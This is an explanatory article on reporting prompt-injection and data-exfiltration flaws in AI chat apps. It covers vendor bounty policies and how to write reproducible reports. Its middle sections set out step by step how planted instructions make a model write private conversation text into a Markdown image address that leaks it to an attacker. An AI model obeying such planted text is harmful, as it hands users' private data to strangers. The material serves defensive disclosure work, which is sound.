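# Reporting and fixing security flaws in consumer AI apps before new input types launch

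## How a new input type turns a minor flaw into a serious one

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the company that makes a product, giving it time to fix the flaw, and then publishing. Researchers and software companies were doing this long before chatbots, and since 2023 researchers have also used it for AI apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. It is harder to apply to these apps because the damage a flaw can do depends heavily on what the app reads, and vendors (the companies that make and run the apps) keep adding to that. The apps first read typed questions, and later files, web pages and email. A flaw that a vendor ranks as minor, perhaps correctly, can become a way to steal private conversations once the next feature ships, even if nobody has changed the faulty code.

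### The parts of an AI app

An AI chat app has four parts that matter here:

- Input channels, meaning any way content reaches the model. Typed text is one. Uploaded files, web pages, email, connected apps and the parameters in a link are others.
- The model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should come next.
- The private data within the model's reach. This includes at least the current conversation. In some products it also includes saved memories, documents or a whole mailbox.
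- Output routes, meaning any way data can leave the app, such as a loaded image, a clicked link, a web request or a call to an outside service.

When an app accepts only typed input from its user, an outsider has no direct way to put text in front of the model. Early work on attacking chatbots assumed this and studied users who typed tricks into their own sessions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that outsiders can reach the model once an app fetches content from elsewhere. An attacker hides instructions where the app is likely to find them. When the victim asks an ordinary question, the app retrieves the instructions and the model follows them. The paper introduced the term indirect prompt injection for this attack. If the model has access to outside tools, it can also send information back to the attacker. Greshake and colleagues tested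 the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors still changed the chatbot's behaviour.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why vendors can't simply teach a model to ignore instructions that come from a web page. It compares the problem with an older one, in which attackers broke into websites by typing database commands into ordinary form fields. Developers largely ended this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database treats the input as data whatever it contains. A language model instead receives the vendor's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved page as one run of tokens (short pieces of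 text), and predicts the next token from all of them together. If a recruiter's app uses a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden line asking for approval, nothing marks that line as text to be scored rather than obeyed. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the problem, and should design their systems on the assumption that the model is "inherently confusable".

Training makes models harder to fool. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, commissioned a test in which none of 720 attempts, across 72 scenarios, succeeded against three of its models. The models were running in its programming tool, Claude Code, with an automatic check on risky actions switched on. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped to coin the term prompt injection, welcomed the result in August 2026 in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* but wanted more independent confirmation. He described an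 attack through a malicious software package that he did not think the check would catch. The test also covers only one tool from one vendor, and Microsoft was still patching successful injections against its own assistant that November.

### One flaw, step by step

Many cases in this field involve the way chat apps display images. These apps let the model format its replies with Markdown, a simple notation for elements such as headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes the image's web address in Markdown. The app converts this into a web image, and the user's browser fetches it as it would on any other page.

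To fetch an image, a browser sends the full address to the server that hosts it. A web address can carry extra text after the file name, and the server's owner can log that text. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, a post on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, describes how this becomes a leak:

1. The attacker gets an instruction in front of the model. It asks the model to include an image from the attacker's server and to write part of the user's conversation into the image's address.
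2. The model writes its reply, with the private text now inside the address.
3. The app displays the reply, and the browser requests the image without asking the user.
4. The attacker's server receives the request and records the address, conversation included.

The server can answer with a single transparent pixel, so the user sees a normal reply. Sending a user's private data to an attacker in this way is called data exfiltration.

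Each component is working as intended. The app shows images, the browser loads them, and the model follows instructions, which is what makes it useful. This is a large part of why people disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw.

### The same flaw with different inputs

The software engineer Roman Samoilenko found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, when an attacker still needed a way to get instructions into text that users entered themselves. Samoilenko used the clipboard. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes a demonstration in which the victim visits the attacker's website and copies some text. A script on the page detects the copying and adds an instruction to the copied text. The victim pastes the result into ChatGPT without reading it through, and the next reply contains the invisible image. In a more ambitious version, the instruction tells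 ChatGPT to add such an image to every later reply, so that each new question the victim types also goes to the attacker.

Samoilenko acknowledged that the trick sometimes failed because the model's output varies from one run to the next. Stealing the user's previous questions or a piece of code was fairly easy, but passwords and access keys were very difficult to extract. If ChatGPT was responding slowly, the victim might notice the odd text appearing. He wrote that the attack used no vulnerability, only "a set of tricks", and agreed that users are responsible for checking what they paste, but he still thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with images. Willison (2023) wrote up the demonstration on 14 April under the same title, and later added that OpenAI had begun to mitigate the leak in December.

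When ChatGPT accepts only typed text, the victim has to visit a particular site, copy text from it, paste that into ChatGPT and overlook the added text. A vendor could in good faith call that low risk.

File uploads remove most of those steps, because the attacker only has to get a file to someone who will ask Claude about it. In July 2023 Rehberger reported the image leak in Claude, which accepted uploaded files. His test file was a short biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction in the middle of a paragraph. Among other things, the instruction asked Claude to put a summary of the user's earlier messages in the image address. People usually upload a document to avoid reading all of it, so the advice to check what you paste no longer helps much.

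With browsing, the victim does not even handle a file. Rehberger found the ChatGPT leak independently, a few days after Samoilenko. His post *ChatGPT Plugins* applied it to plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT retrieve outside content, and showed that whoever controls the retrieved data can take the chat history. SecurityWeek also reported that the attack works when a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a hostile website. This is the clearest example of severity changing within one product, because the plugins used the same image display as the clipboard trick, but the attacker no longer needed anyone to paste anything. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes an equivalent attack on Microsoft's product, in which hidden instructions could make the model search the open page for secrets or personal information and send them out in an image address.

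The browsing version of the flaw still existed in May 2026, when Permiso Security found that ChatGPT was automatically fetching images whose addresses came from a page it had just summarised (The Hacker News, 2026). Permiso was mainly concerned about phishing, because links from the hostile page also appeared as clickable links in an interface that users trust.

Email attacks require the least from the victim, because anyone who knows an address can write to it. In December 2026 the security firm Cato Networks published three such attacks, called ReLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim doesn't have to open the hostile message. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot retrieves the message while answering a legitimate request from the user, and that the data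 then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file or code. On the image route, according to NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026), the browser's request reaches the attacker through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft patched the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

In both the clipboard trick and ReLeak's image route, a model writes private data into an image address and a browser sends it off. The products do not share one code base, however, and ReLeak had to get around defences that did not exist in 2023. ReLeak's image route also works on a victim who uses the product normally, while the clipboard trick needs a careless one.

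### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison drew a rule of thumb from cases like these. He argued that an attacker can easily steal a user's data from any system that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. In the four-part description of an app, these conditions correspond to the private data, any input channel a stranger can write to, and any output route a stranger can receive from. The fourth part, the model, can let a stranger's input send private data out because it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the stranger's.

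Willison supports the rule with fourteen cases from April 2023 to February 2025, including ones in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, xAI's Grok and Claude's iPhone app. He adds three more from the few weeks before he wrote. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave the app.

Applying the rule to a planned feature shows what the feature adds. Web browsing adds untrusted content. An email connection adds both untrusted content and private data, since an inbox holds the user's correspondence and accepts messages from anyone. A feature that seems unrelated to either can give data a way to leave the app. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a page preview in ChatGPT that let data escape despite a setting designed to limit outbound requests.

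The trifecta rule has two weaknesses as a guide to severity. First, it gives only a yes or no. Taken literally, it already applied to ChatGPT in March 2023, with pasted text as the untrusted content. The amount of work the victim had to do changed after that, so a sensible assessment should check for all three ingredients and also count the victim's steps. Second, the rule covers only data theft. Greshake and colleagues list other harms, such as false summaries and links to scam sites, which an attacker can cause without reaching any private data.

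### What happens to a report

A researcher (the reporter) who finds such a flaw and tells the vendor starts a process with five main stages: report, acknowledge, triage, fix and publish. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the newest official account of this process, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

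The reporter sends a description of the flaw, ideally with a minimal demonstration. The vendor acknowledges it within a set time, for which CISA suggests two to three business days. The vendor then triages the report, making a first judgement of whether it is valid, in scope and urgent. CISA advises vendors to put serious fixes ahead of new features, depending on the risk. The vendor fixes the product, ideally lets the reporter confirm that the fix works, and looks for similar flaws. Users learn what was wrong when the flaw is published, normally with a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for that vulnerability.

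Rehberger's Claude report moved through these stages quickly. He submitted it on 12 July 2023, Anthropic validated it on 18 July and closed it on 26 July, and he published his account after the fix. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds a last phase, deployment, in which customers install the fix. This phase mostly disappears for an AI app that runs on the vendor's servers. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* notes that providers of hosted software can often patch most customers quickly. When such an app stays exposed for months, the delay is therefore usually in an earlier stage.

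The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between for reporters and vendors since 1988. Its *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* lists the situations in which a neutral third party helps, including inexperienced reporters, flaws that affect many vendors, and disputes, such as whether a reported behaviour has security implications. The image leak tends to cause that dispute.

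When a reporter asks for help, CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because they are low in severity or it lacks the time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets a provisional publication date, works with the vendor on the fix and shows the reporter and the vendor a draft of the public notice. Its main leverage is publication. If a vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. The reporter can also publish independently at any time.

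It is not always obvious who should receive a report about an AI flaw. CERT/CC once published a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and found no single vendor who could fix it. Prompt injection in general poses the same problem. The image leak is easier to assign, because the company that runs the app decides whether it loads images from any address the model writes.

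## Setting up a way to receive reports and saying what counts

A reporter who knows which company to tell still needs to know where to send the report and whether the company counts something like the image leak as a flaw. A vendor can answer both questions in advance by publishing a disclosure policy, but more than a third of AI vendors don't have one.

### What a vendor needs before the first report

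A workable policy gives reporters a contact, a written scope (the flaw types and products the vendor accepts reports about), a response time, a safe harbour and a rule on publication. Anthropic publishes all of these, and its policy is a useful example because the wording is helpful to reporters in some places and unclear in others.

Providing a contact for reports is the easy part. Many websites list one in a short text file called security.txt, kept in a standard location. Anthropic's file links to a submission form and the company's policy, and has an expiry date of 31 December 2026 so that readers can tell whether it is still maintained. In May 2026 Anthropic closed a separate unpaid reporting programme and sent everyone to its public bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, so reporters have one fewer channel to choose from.

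Anthropic promises in its bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, to acknowledge a report within three business days, as CISA advises. The policy sets no deadline for a fix and commits Anthropic only to its best efforts to finish investigating promptly.

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) offers one to people who test only their own accounts, go no further than they need to prove the flaw, keep none of the data they come across and don't make payment a condition of disclosure. Someone testing the image leak can meet these terms by planting a made-up secret in their own account and then extracting it. But Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and the policy excludes "adversarial testing of our models".

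That exclusion can deny researchers legal protection as well as a reward. Jailbreaks, for example, are techniques that get a model past its own safety rules. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), of the AI safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, point out that searching for jailbreaks breaks vendors' usage policies. Vendors often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels too, so the safe harbour may not clearly apply.

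Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. If the confirmation never came, a researcher could not publish within the rules, so a fixed date after which researchers are free to publish would be fairer.

### What 264 vendors have published

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) measured how common such policies are among AI companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took 264 vendors from product lists by the market analyst Gartner, searched for each vendor's policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms and on the web, and collected 168 documents. They sorted the contents by type of clause and used archived copies to track changes. They also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database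 of AI failures and with 260 academic articles.

Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% pay for reports, 16% accept them without paying, and the rest offer little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mention AI risks. Those 48 tend to have better policies in other respects. For example, 67% of them offer a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the vendors whose policies don't mention AI, and 65% commit to response times, compared with 31%. The researchers attribute this to maturity, since companies with more developed policies are also more likely to have addressed AI.

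The acceptance rates for each flaw type rest on small numbers because they are based on policy mentions of the flaw, not on all 264 vendors in the sample. Vendors accept prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions (71%) and jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%). They accept hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, in 1 of 7 (14%), although the paper's introduction gives 17%. Ten acceptances among 264 vendors means that fewer than 4% commit in writing to considering prompt injection.

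Vendors are more willing to accept a flaw when they define it by its effect. All nine mentions of improper data access and all eight mentions of authorisation failures are in scope. A reporter could describe the image leak as either improper data access or prompt injection.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) make clear which AI reports they want. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explain their rules in some detail. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight send AI issues to a separate address that pays nothing.
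- Silent vendors (115) have a policy or contact but have not updated it for AI. They may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.
- Restrictive vendors (103) are mostly the 96 with no channel. Only seven refuse AI reports outright.

The label "restrictive" makes the industry look more hostile than it is, because most companies in that group have published nothing. The researchers suggest that many of them are young companies without formal security processes.

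They found 33 bounty programmes that publish their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty use the same scale as for other flaws. Of the 13 with separate scales, four pay less for AI flaws. The other nine pay more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, but never more than the top conventional reward.

Archived copies show that vendors often rewrite these policies. The first change that mentioned AI came in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 up to August. Of all 205 changes, 57% concerned scope or which flaws qualify. Vendors kept adjusting their scope after the first version, and Piao and colleagues connect these adjustments with changes in the products. The rules may therefore change between one feature launch and the next.

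The comparison with incidents shows that vendors and the public worry about different things. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of incidents, but few vendors accept reports about either. Privacy breaches made up 11%, but that figure is a poor measure of how often AI apps leak data, because the database relies heavily on news coverage and may never include a leak that a vendor quietly fixes.

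The study describes written policy only. The researchers could not see private bounty programmes or how vendors handle the reports they get.

### Do the large vendors accept data theft by prompt injection?

When Piao and colleagues did their study, OpenAI was one of eight vendors with a separate reporting address that offered no payment. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that lists third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration as qualifying flaws. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's current programme on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, with a single set of rules and rewards for AI flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, covers the consumer version of Copilot. It uses Microsoft's separately published severity table for AI systems, which was current in June 2026.

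| Vendor | Is data theft by prompt injection in scope? | Main condition | Highest listed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (25 March 2026) | Yes, in products that act for the user | The attack works at least half the time | $7,500 |
| Anthropic (7 May 2026) | Not stated | The flaw is in infrastructure or code, not in what the model writes | Not stated |
| Google (6 October 2025) | Yes | A generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw | $15,000 |
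| Microsoft (7 April 2026) | Yes | The attack harms someone other than the attacker | $8,000 |

Google has gone furthest towards listing data leaks as a reportable flaw. Its first scope table for AI, published in October 2023, covered prompt injections that were invisible to victims and changed their account or property (Google, 2023). That wording fits an attack that deletes files better than one that copies them. The 2025 rules list theft of sensitive data separately. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats one of Google's examples, a prompt injection that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The maximum reward for data theft is $15,000 in Google's main products and $10,000 in its lesser ones, according to SecurityWeek. The $30,000 in OODA Loop's headline is the most Google could pay for any single flaw, including bonuses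 for report quality, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

OpenAI's condition, that an attack must succeed at least 50% of the time, is the most debatable. Some threshold is practical. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a model's output varies with context, which makes reports hard to reproduce and judge, and that product teams need reproducible details to act on. But if a hostile email works on one recipient in ten and goes to ten thousand people, a thousand of them lose data. A low success rate is a good reason to ask the reporter for more test runs, but not to reject the report.

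OpenAI also limits this category to agentic products, in which the model acts for the user, such as its browser. A leak in an ordinary chat about an uploaded file might qualify only under a catch-all clause for flaws with a direct path to user harm and a definite remedy. OpenAI's security and safety teams can pass reports between their two programmes, so a reporter who picks the wrong one should not lose out. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a SecurityWeek article reposted by Briefly, says the $7,500 maximum applies to severe, consistently reproducible flaws reported with suggested remedies.

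Microsoft rates stealing another user's data through prompt injection as Critical if it takes no action from the victim and Important if it takes one or more clicks. This is close to counting the victim's steps, which the clipboard and email attacks suggest a vendor should do. But Microsoft does not normally pay for flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", which could easily exclude Samoilenko's clipboard trick. Microsoft would have a fair case for not paying, but the exclusion gives researchers little reason to report the half of the flaw that would matter once the app could read web pages.

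Microsoft pays at most $8,000 for a flaw in the category that includes prompt injection. A reporter who shows a Critical "information disclosure" can receive up to $12,000, and one who shows code injection can receive up to $30,000. One leak might count as both prompt injection and information disclosure, in which case Microsoft pays the higher amount. The difference in rewards could still influence what researchers choose to work on.

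The workplace version of Copilot, the target of the ReLeak attacks, had its own bounty only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and Microsoft opened it only to participants in a hacking event. This gap in coverage matters less now that Microsoft has decided to pay for flaws in all its products, including those that never had a bounty, as ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports.

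Anthropic's policy is the hardest to apply to this question because it does not mention prompt injection. The bounty covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with "model content and responses". The image leak involves both, since the model writes the address and the app's code loads it, so two people at Anthropic could reasonably disagree about whether to accept a report of it. Anthropic has already closed a report of data theft as out of scope by mistake. In practice, though, it accepts more than its wording suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan got AI programming tools to reveal secrets by hiding instructions in the titles and comments of software projects. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub all paid for these reports. Since Anthropic already pays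 for such reports, it would cost the company little to add a sentence to its policy accepting data theft by prompt injection.

### Whether AI flaws need their own process

The large vendors now mostly handle leaks through their bug bounties and send complaints about a model's answers elsewhere. Some researchers think AI needs its own reporting system. Others see no reason to treat a leak differently because a language model caused it.

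Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, make the broadest case for a new system. Under the CVE catalogue's definition, a vulnerability must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A model that treats one group of people worse than another may cause no such harm. They propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, and a process for handling flaws called coordinated flaw disclosure.

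Under this process, the vendor first writes down what the model is and is not for, so that everyone has a standard for judging reports. If people commonly use the model in a way the vendor did not foresee, that use also comes into scope. Software checks whether a reported problem can be reproduced, and an independent panel settles disputes between reporter and vendor.

Cattell and colleagues also argue that reports of AI flaws need different evidence from reports of ordinary bugs. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report that gives an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Fixing the flaw may also require the vendor to retrain the model or change its intended use, whereas an ordinary bug needs only a code change.

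Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a narrower argument about jailbreaks, based on their own experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a technique that worked for many kinds of harmful request, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. The pair also tried the feedback buttons that Google offers for such problems, but found no way to describe a method and received no acknowledgement. Vendors that do run bounties for jailbreaks tend to require confidentiality. Every participant in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for instance, must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

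They want vendors to accept jailbreak reports all year, publish their grading criteria, share findings with one another, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Later, an independent clearing house would receive and grade reports, alert every affected vendor and coordinate publication, much as CERT/CC does for ordinary software. FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI reports to CERT/CC, is an early step toward this.

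Their claim that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons is too strong, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a public form for techniques that reliably extract information about biological threats. They also acknowledge that Anthropic takes reports of cyberattack jailbreaks from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. The claim is more accurate for Google and xAI.

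Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view, that security teams exist to protect certain properties of a system, such as the privacy of user data. If an attacker gets that data, the vendor should pay for the report and fix the problem, whether the attacker used a database command or a sentence in a web page. The researchers find some support for this view in vendors' policies, since vendors most consistently accept AI flaws defined by the property at stake. They also present evidence for the other side, including OpenAI's past argument that problems with models do not suit bug bounties because nobody can fix them directly. Google drew a related distinction in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, the source of the study's title, between loopholes that need a fix and risks that come with a useful feature.

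For data theft, the stronger view is that every leak should be treated the same way, whatever its cause. OpenAI's argument applies only to the model, but vendors usually closed the leaks in Willison's collection by changing the app. A second process would also add another place to send the same report, making it more likely to reach people who cannot change the app.

The case for a separate process is much stronger for problems such as biased answers or jailbreaks, where no data leaks and no single piece of code can be corrected. Reports of these problems need different evidence and different experts. A vendor can handle both kinds of report with one public address and two teams, which is roughly how OpenAI now works. Security teams could also borrow an idea from the proposal by Cattell and colleagues and let the scope expand as people start to use a product in new ways.

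### A scope clause for features that have not launched

None of the four vendors' documents in the comparison covers flaws that do little harm now but would do a lot after the next launch. Anthropic's rule on new features lowers their priority by treating reports on a beta or research preview as "non-core" for the first month after release. The company may want time to find the obvious bugs itself, but reports on a new input channel that launches as a beta would then be non-core during the month when outside testing could help most.

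A vendor might worry that a more generous clause would attract too many speculative reports. Anthropic already reserves the right to close theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools. To limit speculation, the specimen below requires a working demonstration of the part that already exists. The reporter types the hostile instruction into their own session and shows that the app sends data out. The app lacks only a way for a stranger to supply the instruction, and the vendor knows best when it plans to add one. The small initial payment also has a precedent, since Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it only to update its documentation.

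> **Data theft and features we have not launched.** We accept reports of any way to send a user's private data to someone else without the user's informed consent, including prompt injection, whatever its success rate. We accept them even if the attack currently works only when users type or paste the instruction themselves. In that case, we need you to show us the data leaving your own test account and name the kind of input that would let a stranger supply the instruction, such as a file, a web page or an email. You do not need to know whether we plan to add that input. We will pay a fixed sum for a valid report of this kind and keep it open. Before we release a feature that adds the input you named, even in beta, we will test the attack against it and tell you the result. If the attack works, we will pay the rest of the full reward and credit you from the date of your first report. Our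 safe harbour covers this research.

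## Writing a report the vendor can act on

Before a vendor fixes a leak, its security team usually has to reproduce it. In ordinary software, they do this by following the reporter's steps, but in an AI app the same steps can fail to trigger the leak because the model may write a different reply each time. Intermittent flaws therefore need more explanation than most. Vendors may delay or even reject a report that contains too little information, according to CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report*.

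### What to put in the report

CERT/CC's checklist covers the affected version, how the reporter found the flaw, a demonstration, the impact and any deadline, such as the date of a conference talk. A suggested fix is welcome but optional. All of this applies to AI apps, although the version is harder to determine.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that to fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location, which affects the laws that apply. "Claude" could mean any of several models and versions, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most of the reporting forms reviewed in the paper collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The details are also easy to get wrong. The paper's own sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system,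 but its description gives the full results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

For the image leak, how the reporter accessed the model matters as much as which model it was, because the app loads the image. The same model might leak data on a website but not in a phone app that displays images differently. The report should also list relevant settings, such as memory, web search and connected apps. If the app doesn't show the model version, the reporter can write "unknown" and give the time of each test so that the vendor can look up the version.

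The reporter then traces the attack from start to finish, naming the input channel, the private data the attack reached, the output route and everything the victim had to do. CERT/CC's *Basic Vulnerability Report Form* includes a useful question: "What does an attacker gain that the attacker didn't have before?" For the image leak, a careful answer is "the text of the current conversation". A reporter who suspects that saved memories are also at risk but has not tried to extract them should say so. The list of user actions should include routine ones such as pasting text, since Microsoft, for one, rates a leak partly on whether the victim has to click anything.

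All the evidence should come from the reporter's own accounts. To test an email attack, for instance, the reporter can set up two accounts and send the hostile message from one to the other. The planted secret should be a phrase the model could not plausibly produce by chance. If that phrase appears in the reporter's server log, the leak is real. The vendor can then use the log entry, a screen recording and the conversation's identifier to match the test to its own records.

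In a 2026 ChatGPT case, the reporter had no planted secret to help prove a suspected leak. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a reply, received during ordinary use, that appeared to contain a stranger's medical information. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact, but Uzonyi could not show from outside whether the text was someone's real data or a hallucination. OpenAI later reopened the report after an internal review found a genuine technical issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions". It rated the issue critical and paid $2,000, but did not confirm that the text belonged to another user.

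Uzonyi argues that vendors should check their own records before closing a report like this, which seems right because only they can do so. But the report's title gave prompt injection as the cause, and Uzonyi now accepts that no injection was involved. People who report flaws in a closed system rarely know the cause, so they should describe what they saw and mark any explanation as a guess.

### Reporting an attack that sometimes fails

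Suppose a reporter finds the image leak in Quillfern Chat, an invented app that accepts only typed and pasted text. The hidden instruction works on the first try and fails on the second. Telling the vendor either "it works" or "it doesn't work" would be misleading, so the reporter needs to count how many attempts succeed and how many fail.

The count is useful only if the conditions stay the same. The reporter first decides what counts as a success, such as the planted phrase reaching the server, and then uses the same wording every time. Each attempt starts in a new conversation so that earlier attempts aren't in the model's context. The reporter includes every failure. Trying fifty wordings and reporting only the most successful one would overstate the rate.

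Say the attack succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of attempts (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. The range is about 15% to 52%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it would have been 22% to 40%.

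A small number of tests may not show whether a prompt injection meets a rule like OpenAI's, which requires it to work at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number of attempts. Six successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 50%, and ten in 20 with a rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. A reporter whose results are near the threshold should run more tests and give the raw counts whatever the result.

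The report should also tell the vendor how many times to try the attack. If it works 30% of the time, someone who tries once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing. After three tries the chance is still 34%, and after ten it is about 3%. A sentence such as "please try this at least ten times" could keep the vendor from wrongly marking the flaw "not reproducible".

Vendors often update models without telling users, so the attack's success rate can also change between the report and the vendor's test. The reporter should give the test dates and, if the app offers several models, a separate count of successes for each. A count of zero doesn't prove that a model resists the attack, because an attack that works 10% of the time will fail 20 times in a row about one time in eight.

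The model may or may not follow the hidden instruction, but the app's ordinary code loads the image, so that part of the leak doesn't vary in this way. The reporter can test it separately by openly asking Quillfern to display an image from the reporter's own server. If the image loads in 20 of 20 attempts, the vendor can confirm the result in a minute, and it should still hold after the next model update. It makes sense to put this result near the top of the report, especially when the full attack rarely succeeds.

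### Why a low rate can still matter

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people use systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini every day. If an app that can read web pages has 100 million daily users, and one in 100,000 asks about a hostile page on a given day, that is 1,000 people. At a 30% attack success rate, about 300 of them lose data each day. At the bottom of the range, about 150 do.

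Attackers can also send more than one email. If each hostile email has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five emails to the same person works is 83%. At 15% per email, it is still 56%. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, which may be too pessimistic, since a setting that blocks one message could block them all. They could also be too low, because the reporter measured only one wording and a determined attacker would look for a better one.

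Neither calculation applies to Quillfern yet, because its users have to paste in the attacker's text themselves. The vendor could reasonably give the flaw a low rating for now, but the reporter should explain what would raise it.

### Twelve forms and an attempt to replace them

Reporting forms shape what reporters send. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The shortest form, OpenAI's security form, has 7 fields, and the longest, from the US research organisation MITRE, has 53. Only three of the systems allow anonymous reports.

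The survey and interviews brought out five problems:

- Many researchers did not know the reporting channels existed, or which one to use.
- Scope was often unclear, and different forms used incompatible categories.
- Forms collected different information and often missed details that vendors need for triage.
- Recipients rarely passed reports on to other affected companies, so reporters had to do it themselves.
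- Few systems gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. The resulting open-source system, FLARE-AI, is designed to satisfy both. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. If the answer to the last question is yes, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which further fields appear. Six fields are required, and reporters who want to add detail can fill in up to 30.

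FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or select recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the system adds that model's developer to the list. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

This could save a lot of work, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. But they launched FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so reporters should check that their chosen recipient will get the file. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws, which led to improvements. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster triage.

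If a flaw affects only one app, the reporter loses little by using the vendor's own form. Whichever form they choose, they should fill in more than the required fields. In FLARE-AI, both the steps to reproduce a flaw and the success statistics are optional. Longpre and colleagues compared the forms on nearly thirty kinds of information, but none concerned features the vendor has yet to launch, so reporters will have to add those details themselves.

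### When several vendors have the same flaw

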